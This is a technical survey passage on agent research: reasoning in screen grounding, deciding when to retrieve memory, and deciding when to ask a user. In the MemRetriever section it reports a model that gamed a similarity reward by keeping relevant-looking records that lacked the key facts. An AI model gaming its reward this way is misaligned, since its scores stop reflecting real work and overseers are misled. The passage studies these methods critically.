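GUI-C² is fast partly because it writes no reasoning before it clicks. Hu and colleagues argue that reasoning can worsen grounding, and GUI-G1 (2025), an earlier model trained to find targets on screens, supports a limited version of that argument. According to Chen and colleagues, GUI-G1 showed that answering directly can beat step-by-step reasoning on some tasks, and that the value of reasoning varies with the task's type and complexity.

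Published scores don't isolate the effect of training a model to think before acting. On ScreenSpot-Pro, InfiGUI-R1, which was trained this way, scored 35.7%, and GUI-G1, a model of the same size, scored 37.1%. Their training also differed in other ways, and which model scored higher depended on the software. GUI-G1 led by 39.6% to 33.0% on text in computer-aided design programs, but InfiGUI-R1 led by 43.9% to 23.5% on text in operating systems.

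GUI-Eyes writes out its reasoning in both stages and scored higher than both GUI-G1 and InfiGUI-R1, so reasoning doesn't prevent good grounding. It also crops, which the other two don't do. In GUI-C², cropping alone changed the same model's score by 9.4 points, far more than the 1.4-point gap between GUI-G1 and InfiGUI-R1.

Reasoning probably helps an agent more with choosing a target than with locating it on the screen. To remove the page numbers from a document, the agent has to work out which menu item does that. An instruction to click Save already names the button, and written reasoning doesn't make a tiny button any clearer in the image. The invoice agent may likewise need to reason about which account to pay, but probably not about where the Pay button is.

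## Deciding when to retrieve from memory

To find out which account its user chose last month, the invoice agent has to search what it kept from earlier work.

An agent can have useful information in its context, its notes on the current task and its records of earlier tasks. The context is part of the model's input at every step, so it requires no search. The notes preserve facts that the context may have lost or buried, such as a login that failed forty steps ago. The records include past payments, conversations and complete runs. The agent has to decide when to read the notes and records. Deciding what to store is a separate problem, which matters here only because a search can't find what the agent never saved.

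### How a retrieved record can hurt

Last month's payment record may list an account that the supplier has since closed. Suppose the agent pays correctly 80% of the time without memory, 95% of the time with a current record, and 50% of the time with an outdated one. If a search returns a current record with probability $q$, reading the record helps only when $0.95q + 0.50(1-q) > 0.80$, which means $q$ must be above two thirds. The agent often cannot tell whether a record is outdated.

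*ADAMEM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of harm in WebShop, the simulated online shop. An agent without memory scored 71.4 out of 100 for how well its purchases matched the request. Synapse, an earlier method that retrieves a complete past run at the start of each task, lowered the score to 65.4. ReasoningBank, which retrieves advice distilled from past runs, lowered it to 68.6. Zhang and colleagues blame the timing, because both methods search while the agent is still on the shop's home page, which contains too little information to find a relevant run.

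Retrieving long records can also distract the agent from its task. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, Synapse's success rate fell from 52.1% with one retrieved run to 47.8% with sixteen. ADAMEM condenses the retrieved runs into short advice, and its success rate rose from 54.0% to 64.0% over the same range. Synapse also used 117,000 tokens per task, compared with 77,000 for the agent without memory, because the retrieved run stays in the context.

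*Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) argues that agents gain little from retrieval early on, when they have few records, but can retrieve and reuse an old plan when a goal recurs.

An agent that declines to read its memory acts as it would without one, so declining can prevent harm and save tokens but can't raise success above the level of an agent without memory. Any gain above that level has to come from what the agent reads. Timing can affect this, since a search from a page of results may find better records than a search from the home page. The fixed-effort baseline for memory is therefore the same agent reading at every opportunity.

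### A yes-or-no request before each action

In ADAMEM, the agent writes its reasoning and a tentative action, then states whether it wants to read memory. If it doesn't, it takes the tentative action. Otherwise, the software searches for the most similar past situation among all the steps of earlier successful runs (1,596 of them for ALFWorld). The search returns what the agent did in that situation and how the rest of the run went. The agent condenses this into one to three pieces of advice and chooses its action again.

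One version discards the advice after a single action. Another uses less compute by keeping the advice until the agent asks for more. In both, the agent follows a prompt to decide when to read, without any reinforcement learning. The first version's prompt recommends reading when several actions look equally good or when the agent's own reasoning contains words such as "maybe".

The table gives success rates on ALFWorld for a 4-billion-parameter model.

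| Method | When it reads memory | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Never | 45.2% |
| Synapse | Once, at the start | 52.1% |
| ADAMEM, keeps its advice | 11.8% of steps | 54.0% |
| ADAMEM, discards its advice | 33.9% of steps | 54.5% |
| ADAMEM, forced to read | Every step | 65.5% |

Forcing the agent to read from memory at every step raised success by 11 percentage points over letting it choose. The agent must therefore have skipped reading at many steps where memory would have helped. Reading at every step uses about 6,000 tokens per step, compared with 2,100 without memory, so letting the agent choose saves tokens. The version that keeps its advice saves the most. It uses 90,000 tokens per task, compared with 150,000 for the version that discards its advice, and has nearly the same success rate.

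Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which the agent had to find a butter knife and had been advised to search the cabinets and drawers. After opening 17 cabinets and 7 drawers without finding it, the agent decided that the advice was still sound and the search was incomplete. It did not ask for new advice and ran out of steps. An agent that judges its own need for memory can miss that need because of the same mistaken belief that keeps it stuck. In another run, the agent was looking for soap and asked for new advice after finding four cabinets empty. The new advice sent it to the countertop, where the soap was.

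Zhang and colleagues also trained the model to write better advice. They fine-tuned it on advice from successful runs, keeping only the advice that had changed the agent's next action. This filter applies Howard's principle to advice. Checking only the next action is enough because the agent discards its advice after one action.

This supervised training targeted the content of the advice rather than its timing. Success on ALFWorld rose from 54.5% to 59.8%, while the share of steps with a memory search rose only from 34% to 36%, so most of the gain probably came from better advice. (One table in the paper gives 65.5% for the fine-tuned version, the same figure as for reading at every step.) When Zhang and colleagues trained on advice from successful runs without filtering for whether it had changed an action, the WebShop score fell from 76.1 to 73.9. With the filter, it rose by 1.3 points.

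The records mattered more than the advice written from them. When the agent was forced to read from memory at every step, giving it the raw record instead of advice lowered success from 65.5% to 59.3%. Having it write advice without any record lowered success to 34.8%, about ten points below the agent without memory. In one run without records, the agent tried to "move" a knife to a side table before walking there, and nothing happened. It concluded that "move" was the wrong verb and advised itself to use "put", which the simulation doesn't accept.

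### A second agent that reminds or stays silent

An agent may also forget what it learned earlier in the same task. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second agent to notice when this happens. After every step, this memory agent reads the last eight messages and updates its notes on stable facts, such as file paths and the user's requirements, and on earlier attempts, such as commands that failed. It then either sends the acting agent a short reminder or sends nothing. The acting agent sees the reminder only in its next call, so reminders don't accumulate in its context.

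In one airline task, a passenger claimed Gold status and asked for compensation. Without reminders, the agent paid it even though it had already looked up the account, which listed the passenger as an ordinary member. When reminders were added, the memory agent told it to rely on the verified record.

In the main experiments, the memory agent was Claude Opus 4.6 with a prompt and no further training. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, it raised the success rate of the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 37.6% to 45.9%. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, it raised Sonnet's rate from 55.0% to 61.8%. When Opus 4.6 was also the acting agent, the gains shrank to about 2.5 points on each benchmark (two of the 85 tasks on Terminal-Bench). Some of Sonnet's gain may therefore come from having a stronger model monitor it.

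Wu and colleagues then varied what Sonnet received on τ²-Bench.

| What the acting agent receives | Success |
|---|---|
| No memory | 55.0% |
| All the notes, at every step | 58.6% |
| A reminder at every step | 61.5% |
| A reminder or silence, as the memory agent chooses | 61.2% |
| Reminders from a memory agent that keeps no notes | 60.8% |
| Ten records from Mem0, a general memory search system | 60.8% |

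The memory agent that could stay silent completed one task fewer than the one that always wrote a reminder. Wu and colleagues point out that the agent that could stay silent has the higher success rate if the three businesses count equally, 64.3% to 63.5%, but that reversal depends on three of the 50 airline tasks. Choosing what to show seems to help more than choosing when to show it, since a reminder at every step led to about eight more completed tasks than the complete notes did. Even this is uncertain, because each success rate has a standard error of about three percentage points and a second run of the same memory agent differed by two tasks.

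Wu and colleagues don't report the share of steps on which the memory agent intervened. Not intervening saves little computation, because the memory agent still has to read the messages and update its notes at every step.

Wu and colleagues also trained a cheaper memory agent, Qwen3.5-27B, alongside an acting agent, a larger Qwen model with fixed parameters. They first trained the memory agent to imitate runs of a prompted memory agent, including its choices to stay silent. They then trained it with GRPO, using the acting agent's success as the reward. Because that reward comes only at the end of a task, they concentrated the updates on turns they had identified from earlier rollouts as likely to affect the outcome.

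On validation tasks, the untrained memory agent lowered the average reward from 0.709 to 0.693. Training it by imitation raised the reward to 0.720, and GRPO then raised it to 0.734. The number of solved tasks stayed at 58 after GRPO, so there is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning improved the reminders. On Terminal-Bench, which was not part of the training, the fully trained memory agent helped the larger model complete three more of the 85 tasks. Wu and colleagues don't report a result there for imitation alone.

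### Separate rewards for when and what

An agent can fail the same task because it got bad advice or because it got good advice at the wrong moment. *Mem-π* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the decision about when to give advice separately from the decision about what advice to give.

Mem-π uses a separate 7-billion-parameter model to write a new hint for each task instead of searching a store of records. The model learns from hints distilled from earlier runs and keeps what it learned in its parameters, which lets it adapt old experience to a new request. In one test, the task needed three rows of a table, but the closest stored hint came from a task about the top two. A retrieval system therefore gave the agent a hint to read two rows, while Mem-π wrote a hint to read three.

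After this supervised stage, the model would always write a hint. Ordinary sampling might then produce no silent attempts to compare with, which is the same problem AdaptThink has with direct answers. For each training task, Wang and colleagues therefore force one attempt without a hint and $G-1$ attempts with different hints. The acting agent carries out each attempt, and they compute

$$\Delta = R_{\text{silent}} - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j=1}^{G-1} R_j$$

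where $R$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus a small penalty for the length of any hint. The token that chooses silence gets an advantage of $\Delta$, and the token that chooses to give a hint gets $-\Delta$. The words of a hint get the usual GRPO advantage, which compares them only with the other hints for that task. If silence did better than the average hint, the words get no update at all.

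Suppose the invoice agent fails without a hint and succeeds with three out of four hints. Ignoring the length penalty, $\Delta$ is 0 − 0.75 = −0.75, so the choice to give a hint gets an advantage of +0.75. The words in the three successful hints get +0.58, and those in the failed one get −1.73. If the agent had also succeeded without a hint, $\Delta$ would be +0.25, and training would make silence more likely without changing how the hints are worded.

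When every attempt succeeds, the length penalty gives the silent attempt a slightly higher reward, so the model gradually learns not to give hints for tasks the agent can already do. This effect stays small because the method doesn't divide $\Delta$ by a standard deviation. It does divide by one when training the words of the hints, however. If silence fails and every hint succeeds, the hints' rewards differ only because of length, and GRPO magnifies that difference as described earlier.

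Wang and colleagues trained Mem-π with a small acting agent, then tested it with GPT-5.4-mini. On WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites, the success rate was 27.1% without memory, 31.4% when the agent retrieved the most similar stored hint, and 43.1% with Mem-π. Mem-π's gains over no memory were smaller on WorkArena, which uses business software (42.0% to 50.3%), and on ALFWorld (85.3% to 91.6%).

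Mem-π gave a hint on about 29% of the easiest WebArena tasks and 87% of the hardest, which is the pattern one would want. However, the paper's breakdown by difficulty is hard to reconcile with its main result. The overall gain is 16.0 points, but the largest gain in any difficulty group is 9.7, and an average across the groups can't be higher than the largest group's gain.

After the supervised stage alone, with a hint for every task, overall success was 35.0%. Reinforcement learning added 8.1 points. Among the individual websites, by far the largest increase was on the site-administration tasks, where success rose from 17.4% to 42.8%. The agent without memory completed only 14.6% of these tasks, so withholding hints can explain almost none of that increase, and the hints themselves must have improved.

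Mem-π probably helped on other tasks by giving no hint. The agent solved ten tasks both without memory and with Mem-π, but failed them with retrieved hints. In one, it had to find the best way to store 40 game cards, and the retrieved hint narrowed its search to a single type of case. Mem-π gave no hint, and the agent searched more broadly. The agent solved another 19 tasks only with Mem-π, which again suggests that the content of the hints mattered.

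Replacing the forced comparison with ordinary GRPO lowered WebArena success from 43.1% to 38.3%. That change affects how the model learns both when to give a hint and how to word it, so the result doesn't separate their effects. A cleaner test would force the trained model to give a hint on every task.

Hints from a model's parameters also have no source that a person can check. They may be good enough for finding the payments page, but an agent that needs a supplier's account number should look up the record.

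### Searching until the evidence is sufficient

Some questions need several records. To check an unusually high invoice, the agent may need last month's bill, the supplier's notice of a price rise and the user's message approving the increase. After each search, the agent has to decide whether to search again or stop.

Jiang, Li and Li (2026), in *MemRetriever*, train a 4-billion-parameter model to make this decision. The model can send several queries at once, send one targeted query, or filter what it has found and judge whether that is enough. A separate model then answers the question from the remaining evidence. After a supervised stage, GRPO trains the searching model with a reward that includes, for each search,

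$$\text{Cov}(E_t) - \text{Cov}(E_{t-1}) - \lambda C_t$$

Here $E_t$ is the evidence collected by step $t$, $\text{Cov}$ measures how much of the necessary evidence it contains, and $C_t$ is the penalty for the queries, weighted by $\lambda$. A search that finds nothing new therefore lowers the reward. When the model stops, it also receives a reward for the quality of its final answer.

The model receives a separate reward for filtering, which is 0.1 for each redundant record it removes, up to 0.3, but only if no necessary fact is lost. Each lost fact subtracts 0.6. Jiang and colleagues had first rewarded the model for keeping records whose wording resembled the correct evidence. It learned to keep records that looked relevant but lacked the key fact, so its reward rose while its answers got no better. Similarly, an old invoice from the right supplier may closely resemble the one the agent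 needs but list the wrong account.

If filtering never removes a necessary fact, the coverage terms add up to the final coverage, regardless of which search found each fact. GRPO gives the whole attempt a single advantage. The step rewards therefore give partial credit to an attempt that finds half the evidence, but they don't single out the search that found it. Jiang and colleagues report that the trained model retrieved better evidence than the larger DeepSeek-v4-Flash on LongMemEval, a test of memory for long chat histories, and that reinforcement learning improved on the supervised stage.

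Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *All-in-One Memory*, go further and score every decision. Their agent, AiO-Mem, chooses whether to search or stop and, after each search, whether to add a note from the results. Once the attempt is complete, a separate reward model with access to the correct answer and evidence scores each decision. The reward model learned first from rules about how much evidence each decision uncovered, and then from the judgments of a stronger language model. The stronger model can catch, for example, a note that cites the right message but attaches a detail from another event.

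The reward for an attempt is calculated by averaging the scores within each kind of decision and then averaging across the kinds. Suppose an attempt has three searches with scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, two added notes with 0.9 and 0.7, and a stop with 0.9. The averages are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, so the reward is 0.77. The decision to stop counts as much as all the searches together, however many there are. But the reward includes no explicit penalty for each search. As in MemRetriever, every token in the attempt also gets the same advantage, so a well-timed stop at the end of a poor search can still get a negative advantage.

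On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, AiO-Mem scored 61.0 on F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference answer. Mem-T, the best earlier method that also used reinforcement learning, scored 58.7. Ordinary retrieval scored 41.6, and putting the whole conversation in the context scored 31.5. On a wider set of memory tasks, AiO-Mem averaged 74.7, compared with 66.4 for the next best system.

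Reinforcement learning accounts for a modest part of this. The same system with an untrained model scored 55.8 on LoCoMo, so training added 5.2 points. Removing the notes lowered the score by 10.1 points. None of the ablations replaces the decision to stop with a fixed number of searches, so they don't measure how much that decision helps. Some indirect evidence suggests it doesn't help much on these questions, since the scores were 59.3, 60.7, 61.0 and 59.8 with limits of 4, 6, 8 and 10 steps.

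Both methods also need training questions labeled with the correct evidence. A developer can get these from a benchmark, but a company's payment history has no labels showing which old message should have been used to settle each invoice.

### Summaries before details

How much of a record an agent reads can matter as much as whether it reads the record at all. *APDMem* (Fu, Kulkarni et al., 2026) stores each past chat session at four levels of detail: a summary, a list of key facts, notes on each exchange, and the original messages. The agent searches the summaries, opens the key facts of promising sessions, and reads the more detailed levels only if something is still missing. It can also review what it has found and write new queries. A prompt controls all of this, without reinforcement learning.

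For example, a user asks for the name of a dessert shop in Orlando that serves giant milkshakes. The summaries lead the agent to the right session. The key facts confirm the topic, but neither they nor the notes on each exchange include the name, so the agent opens the original messages and finds the name there. If the user instead asks how old they were when a friend was born, the agent needs only the key facts from two sessions, which each give one person's age.

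Fu and colleagues tested APDMem on 500 questions from LongMemEval, each with a history of about 48 sessions. With GPT-4.1, it answered 87.8% correctly, compared with 84.0% for SimpleMem, the best earlier system, and 56.7% for GPT-4.1 alone with the whole history in its context. APDMem opened an average of 3.7 sessions per question, or 8% of the history. In 74% of cases it went no further than the key facts, and in 20% it read the original messages.

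In their ablations, a version with fixed retrieval, which finds sessions through the same summaries but always reads every level, answered 83.2% of questions correctly. Letting the agent choose raised accuracy by 4.6 points, or 23 questions, the clearest advantage over fixed retrieval among these methods. However, the agent decides more than when to retrieve, because it can also split up a question and search again with different words. Accuracy fell to 84.6% when the agent could not review its evidence. Searching only the original messages, with no summaries and no choices, gave 77.0%, so organizing the records helped at least as much as letting the agent choose among them.

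The method uses many tokens even though the agent opens only 8% of the sessions. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, the agent used an average of 124,300 tokens and 37.7 seconds per question before writing its final answer. Summarizing the entire history in advance had taken 145,400 tokens. Some of the tokens and time per question go to writing the key facts and notes when the agent first opens a session. The system saves them, so later questions about the same sessions should take fewer tokens and less time.

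## Deciding when to ask a person

The invoice agent can ask its user which account a new supplier uses if its records don't show it. People can provide facts, judgment and authority that an agent can't get from a search, but they reply slowly and will answer only a limited number of questions.

### Information, advice and permission

An agent may need a fact that the user left out, such as which account to pay. For *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded a week of web tasks that four blind or low-vision people gave to an agent. Of the 576 requests the agent could in principle carry out, 19% left out necessary details and 13% had several equally good answers. When one participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, the agent picked one of several at the same price without mentioning the other flavors, so the participant didn't know there was a choice and couldn't state a preference.

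An agent may also want advice on a hard step, for example when the accounting software shows an error that it can't clear. The value of advice depends on who gives it, since a bookkeeper may know less about the software than the agent does. (AGILE, a system covered later, learns when to ask an expert.)

An agent may ask for permission before an irreversible step, such as a payment. If it is already 99.9% sure that the payment is correct, it will probably learn nothing new from the answer. The user may still want to approve the payment, because it is the user's money and the agent's confidence may be misplaced. A reward for correct payments doesn't account for the user's wish to approve them, which is a reason to require permission by a fixed rule.

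### How a person differs from a tool

A person replies more slowly than a search tool and may tire of being asked, while the tool works as well on the hundredth call as on the first. *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) warns that unlimited questions can make a person's later advice worse. Someone who has approved fifty routine payments may approve the next one without reading it.

Each question can therefore make later ones less valuable, and a fixed penalty per question does not account for this. None of the methods below trains an agent with people whose answers become careless, although one uses simulated users who eventually stop answering.

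### Search again or wait for an answer?

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that lacks one piece of information. In each period, the agent can search its records or work on parts of the task that don't need the information. It can also send a question, keep searching while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

Suppose the agent has sent its question, has no other work to do, and the person is busy this period. Let $c$ be the cost of a search, $\eta$ the cost of the person's time to answer, and $w$ the cost of each period of delay. If the person is available in any given period with probability $a$, the answer takes another $1/a$ periods on average, so the expected wait costs $w/a$. A successful search saves both the answer and the wait. The agent should therefore search again if

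$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c$$

where $q(k)$ is the chance that the next search succeeds after $k$ failures. Looking one step ahead is exact here, because each failure makes the next search less promising.

The chance falls because a failure suggests that the information may not be in the records at all. If it is there with probability $p$, and a search finds it with probability $\alpha$ when it is there, then

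$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p(1-\alpha)^k}$$

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, $p$ is 0.6, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the person is available half the time. The penalty is 1 for an answer, 1 for each period of delay and 0.10 for a search. A successful search therefore avoids a penalty of 1 + 1/0.5 = 3.

| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next succeeds | Expected saving | Search again? |
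|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 0.90 | Yes |
| 1 | 21.4% | 0.64 | Yes |
| 2 | 13.6% | 0.41 | Yes |
| 3 | 7.9% | 0.24 | Yes |
| 4 | 4.3% | 0.13 | Yes |
| 5 | 2.2% | 0.07 | No |

The agent should give up after five failures. If the person were available only one period in ten, a successful search would save 11, and the agent should give up after seven.

This rule applies once the agent has asked. When it should ask also depends on the penalty for the interruption itself. In the same example, the agent should ask immediately if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three failed searches if it is 8. When the penalty is small, it is best to ask first and search while waiting.

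Having other work can also make it better for an agent to ask sooner. Suppose the records have a 50% chance of containing the answer, one search would show whether they do, and an interruption carries a penalty of 1. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, so the person answers half the time. An agent with one period of other work left should ask immediately and do that work if the person is available. The person then answers 75% of the time, but the task finishes sooner. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent uses someone's attention.

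The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct, so it doesn't account for outdated records. It also assumes that the agent knows the probabilities and never acts on a guess. *ColorAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone agent with a simpler approach, which relies on the user's history when it has one and asks when it doesn't.

### Several agents sharing one person

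A company's agents may all send questions to the same person, such as a bookkeeper. Wang and colleagues show that no score based on each task alone can always put the questions in the best order. In their example, task A is urgent, and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10% chance. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first while A's agent searches, because that agent will probably find the answer and leave the person free for C.

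Each question therefore carries a further penalty for the delay it causes others. If two agents can only wait for the person, this penalty is the less urgent task's delay penalty per period multiplied by the expected wait. For example, if the delay penalties are 4 and 1 per period and the person is available half the time, the expected wait is 2 periods and the further penalty is 1 × 2 = 2.

Wang and colleagues built a policy that estimates this cost for every pair of tasks. On 864 small simulated sets of tasks, its total cost was on average within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking. Its advantage over a policy that ignores the other agents grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

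The policy was also tested with language-model agents choosing suppliers. In one setting, four agents shared a simulated person who was available a quarter of the time. A search cost 1.5 and had a 24% chance of success, and a successful search saved the agent 0.5 + 1/0.25 = 4.5. The expected saving of 1.08 was less than the cost, so agents that considered only their own task never searched. Coordinated agents also took into account that a successful search shortened the wait for the others. They searched 3.6 times per set of tasks and asked three questions instead of four, which lowered the average cost from 46.6 to 40.3. Results varied widely over the ten sets of tasks, but the average saving was close to the model's prediction. When the person was always available, coordination made little difference.

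This policy uses dynamic programming rather than reinforcement learning. An agent trained with a fixed penalty per question would miss the effect, because the right penalty depends on how many other agents are waiting.

### What a price per question does

Suppose a correct payment earns 1, a wrong one loses $L$, and the agent is sure of its best guess with probability $p$. If asking always gives the right answer at a price $\lambda$, the agent earns $1 - \lambda$ by asking and $p - (1-p)L$ by paying now. It should therefore ask if

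$$(1-p)(1+L) > \lambda$$

In the earlier two-account example, this is why the agent prefers asking to an immediate payment only when a wrong payment is expensive.

If the penalty for asking is too high, the agent guesses. With two possible accounts, it is always at least 50% sure of one of them, so if a wrong payment earns a reward of 0, any penalty above 0.5 stops it from ever asking. If the penalty is too low, the agent leaves its work to the user. At a penalty of 0.01, it asks unless it is at least 99% sure.

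The usual reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure makes guessing look safer than it is. With a penalty of 0.10 for asking, that reward teaches the agent to pay without asking once it is 90% sure. If a wrong payment should score −4 instead of 0, the agent should keep asking until it is 98% sure. A developer may think the penalty for asking is too high when the reward actually understates the harm from an error.

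Whether asking is worthwhile also depends on how good the adviser is. Asmar and Kochenderfer's agents maintain a belief about their adviser's quality and update it after each suggestion. A planning algorithm computes the policy in advance. In Tag, a game in which the agent chases a moving target, an agent that assumed a good adviser asked 21.6 questions per round when the suggestions were random. An agent that learned the adviser's quality asked 0.33 and scored much higher (−11.3, compared with −15.0). With a good adviser, both asked between three and four questions and scored about the same.

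In RockSample, a game in which a rover looks for valuable rocks, each question to an adviser carried a penalty of 1. The agents that were unsure of their adviser never asked, even when the adviser was excellent, because they didn't expect a question to be worth the penalty. As a result, they never found out that the adviser was good. An agent that assumed a good adviser asked 2.7 questions per round and scored 11.8, compared with 10.2 for an agent without an adviser. But this assumption was risky too, because the agent's score fell to 3.2 when the adviser's suggestions were random.

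### Limits and triggers

A developer can also limit the number of questions instead of penalizing each one. Asmar and Kochenderfer's agents can see how many questions they have left, like the budget-conditioned policies described earlier. In Tag, agents with one question per round did only modestly better than agents without an adviser. When the adviser got worse partway through, agents that tracked its quality recovered better than those that didn't, but for a time they still did worse than an agent without an adviser.

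Another option is to ask only when learning stalls. Muraleedharan and J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, test this method, called SPARQ, on a simulated robot arm that learns to pick up a cube. The robot asks for help when its performance drops by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. A simulated expert then chooses the next action. The robot must wait for a cooldown period before asking again, and it can ask only a limited number of questions in total. Each question also subtracts a small amount from its reward.

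| When the robot asks | Final success | Share of question budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% |

SPARQ asked half as many questions as a method that asked at every step, but asking at random did just as well with slightly fewer. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that SPARQ's trigger picked better moments to ask. Muraleedharan and J H suggest that the task was so simple that help was about equally useful at any time. They argue that SPARQ spreads its questions more evenly, which may be easier on a person. The experiment covers only one simulated task, and they leave repeated training runs to future work.

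SPARQ also decides when to ask a teacher during training, which is different from deciding when to ask a user during a task. If an invoice agent's success rate is rising steadily, a trigger based on its overall progress wouldn't make it ask about an invoice with two plausible accounts.

### Learning when a question is necessary

Without training, language models are poor at judging when to ask a person. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model has to work out which object a user means. Before training, it asked something in 51.9% of the conversations that needed no question and asked nothing in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers to add an item to the cart or help with something else, and few were about which object the user meant.

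Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use reinforcement learning to teach a model both when to ask and what to ask. Their method, CIGAsk, adds two rewards to the score for the final answer. One measures how much the user's reply helps:

$$\text{IG}_t = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid \text{conversation with the reply}) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid \text{conversation without it})$$

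Here $y^*$ is the correct answer and $P_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability according to a frozen copy of the model. This is close to the reward that De Sabbata and colleagues gave for useful reasoning, but it credits a person's reply instead of a chain of thought. The method clips the gain at both ends, then multiplies it by 0.3 to get the reward for each question. Freezing the copy prevents the reward from drifting as the model changes.

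The other reward depends on whether people labeled the request ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request. It loses 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one, and gets nothing extra for answering a clear request directly.

The main test uses questions about financial tables. For example, the user asks for an operating loss without saying which of two years they mean. GPT-4o plays the user and has access to the intended question.

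| Method | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 0% | 0% | 0.312 |
| Always asks first | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |
| Prompted to choose | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.481 |
| Supervised training | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| CIGAsk | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

Supervised training improved the answers, but the model never asked questions. CIGAsk asked about most ambiguous requests, and about far fewer without the reward based on the labels. But only 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. At the rates in the table, out of 1,000 requests the model would ask about roughly 140 ambiguous ones and 220 clear ones, so about 60% of the interruptions would be unnecessary. The reward based on the labels also depends only on whether the model asked at all, so it doesn't penalize a second or third question.

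Reinforcement learning can also make a model stop asking too soon. *When to Ask, When to Answer* includes ambiguous conversations that require two or three questions. A model trained with ArCHer, which trains on whole conversations, asked the right number in 64.7% of those that needed two and 34.2% of those that needed three. Supervised training alone reached 89.1% and 66.7%. In most of its errors, the ArCHer model answered too early, usually one question short. The two papers' results differ on how well supervised training works, so its success probably depends a lot on the task and the examples.

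Asking early matters more on a long task, because a misunderstanding can waste all the work that follows. *IntentRL* (2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model to ask what a user wants before another system starts a long research report. The training penalizes trivial or repeated questions.

### Simulated users and real ones

Reinforcement learning requires far more conversations than people are willing to have, so researchers use language models as simulated users. These users typically know exactly what they want and answer whatever the agent asks. If a simulated user is too helpful, the agent can learn to rely on answers that a real person wouldn't give.

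M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, tested whether such training carries over to people. They started with detailed descriptions of images, hid some of the details and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. An assistant could question a simulated user who knew the full description but was told to reveal details only when asked. The assistant's reward was the share of hidden details that its final description recovered.

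The simulated users have limited patience, and the assistant doesn't know when they will stop answering. So it has a reason to ask the most useful questions first, even though this reward has no penalty per question. For example, if a user wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalog, a question about the table is more useful than one about the food.

M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, in which participants wrote their own requests and stopped when they liked. Participants matched a reference image significantly better with the trained assistant than with the original model, answered significantly fewer questions, and spent less time. This is good evidence that an agent can learn to ask useful questions from simulated users.

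However, participants had an image to match, so they had a definite answer to most questions. The people in Peng and colleagues' study often didn't know that a choice existed. Peng and colleagues built an agent, Morae, that pauses to show the options and how they differ. It relies on prompts rather than reinforcement learning. In a study with ten blind or low-vision participants, Morae helped them complete more tasks and choose options closer to their preferences than other agents did, including OpenAI's Operator.

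### Asking while operating a screen

An agent that operates a screen may not discover what it needs to ask until partway through a task. For *VeriOS*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025) collected 622 screenshots from phones, tablets, computers and websites. About 60% show what the paper calls untrustworthy situations, in which the agent should ask before acting. The user may have left out information, there may be several valid choices, the device may have a problem, such as a lost connection, or the next action may be sensitive, such as sharing the user's location.

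Each of these screenshots comes with a suitable question and a person's answer. Wu and colleagues split every example into two exercises. In the first, the model gets the screenshot, identifies the situation and writes the question. In the second, it also gets the question and answer, and chooses the action. After supervised training on both, the current version adds GRPO, with half the reward for identifying the situation and writing the question, and half for choosing the action.

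The table gives the 32-billion-parameter model's rate of correct actions.

| Situation | Original model | After supervised training | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several valid choices | 10% | 45% | 48% |
| Missing information | 14% | 71% | 73% |
| Problem with the device or app | 36% | 82% | 84% |
| Sensitive action | 78% | 93% | 94% |
| Ordinary screen | 61% | 70% | 70% |

Nearly all the improvement came from supervised training. The overall rate was 69.0% before GRPO. The paper reports 73.8% after it, but the five separate rates imply only about 70%. Performance on ordinary screens also rose, so learning to ask didn't make the agent worse at routine work.

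Some of the improvement may come from the person telling the agent what to do. In one example, a pop-up blocks the screen and the person's answer names the button to click. The reward doesn't penalize questions, and because the tests cover single steps, they don't show how often the agent would interrupt someone during a whole task.

In *Navi-plus*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) study only missing information. They took recorded phone and web tasks, removed one detail from each instruction, and added a question and answer to recover it. They used supervised training to teach agents an ASK action. On phone tasks, removing the detail lowered an 8-billion-parameter agent's rate of correct steps from 67.6% to 59.6%, and the ASK action brought it back up to 67.2%.

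This recovery depends partly on how Cheng and colleagues scored the agent. A recording marks one step as the place to ask, and ordinary scoring counts an earlier question as a mistake. They instead accepted early questions, gave the agent the answer, and let it predict its action again. Without this adjustment, the rate was 62.5%.

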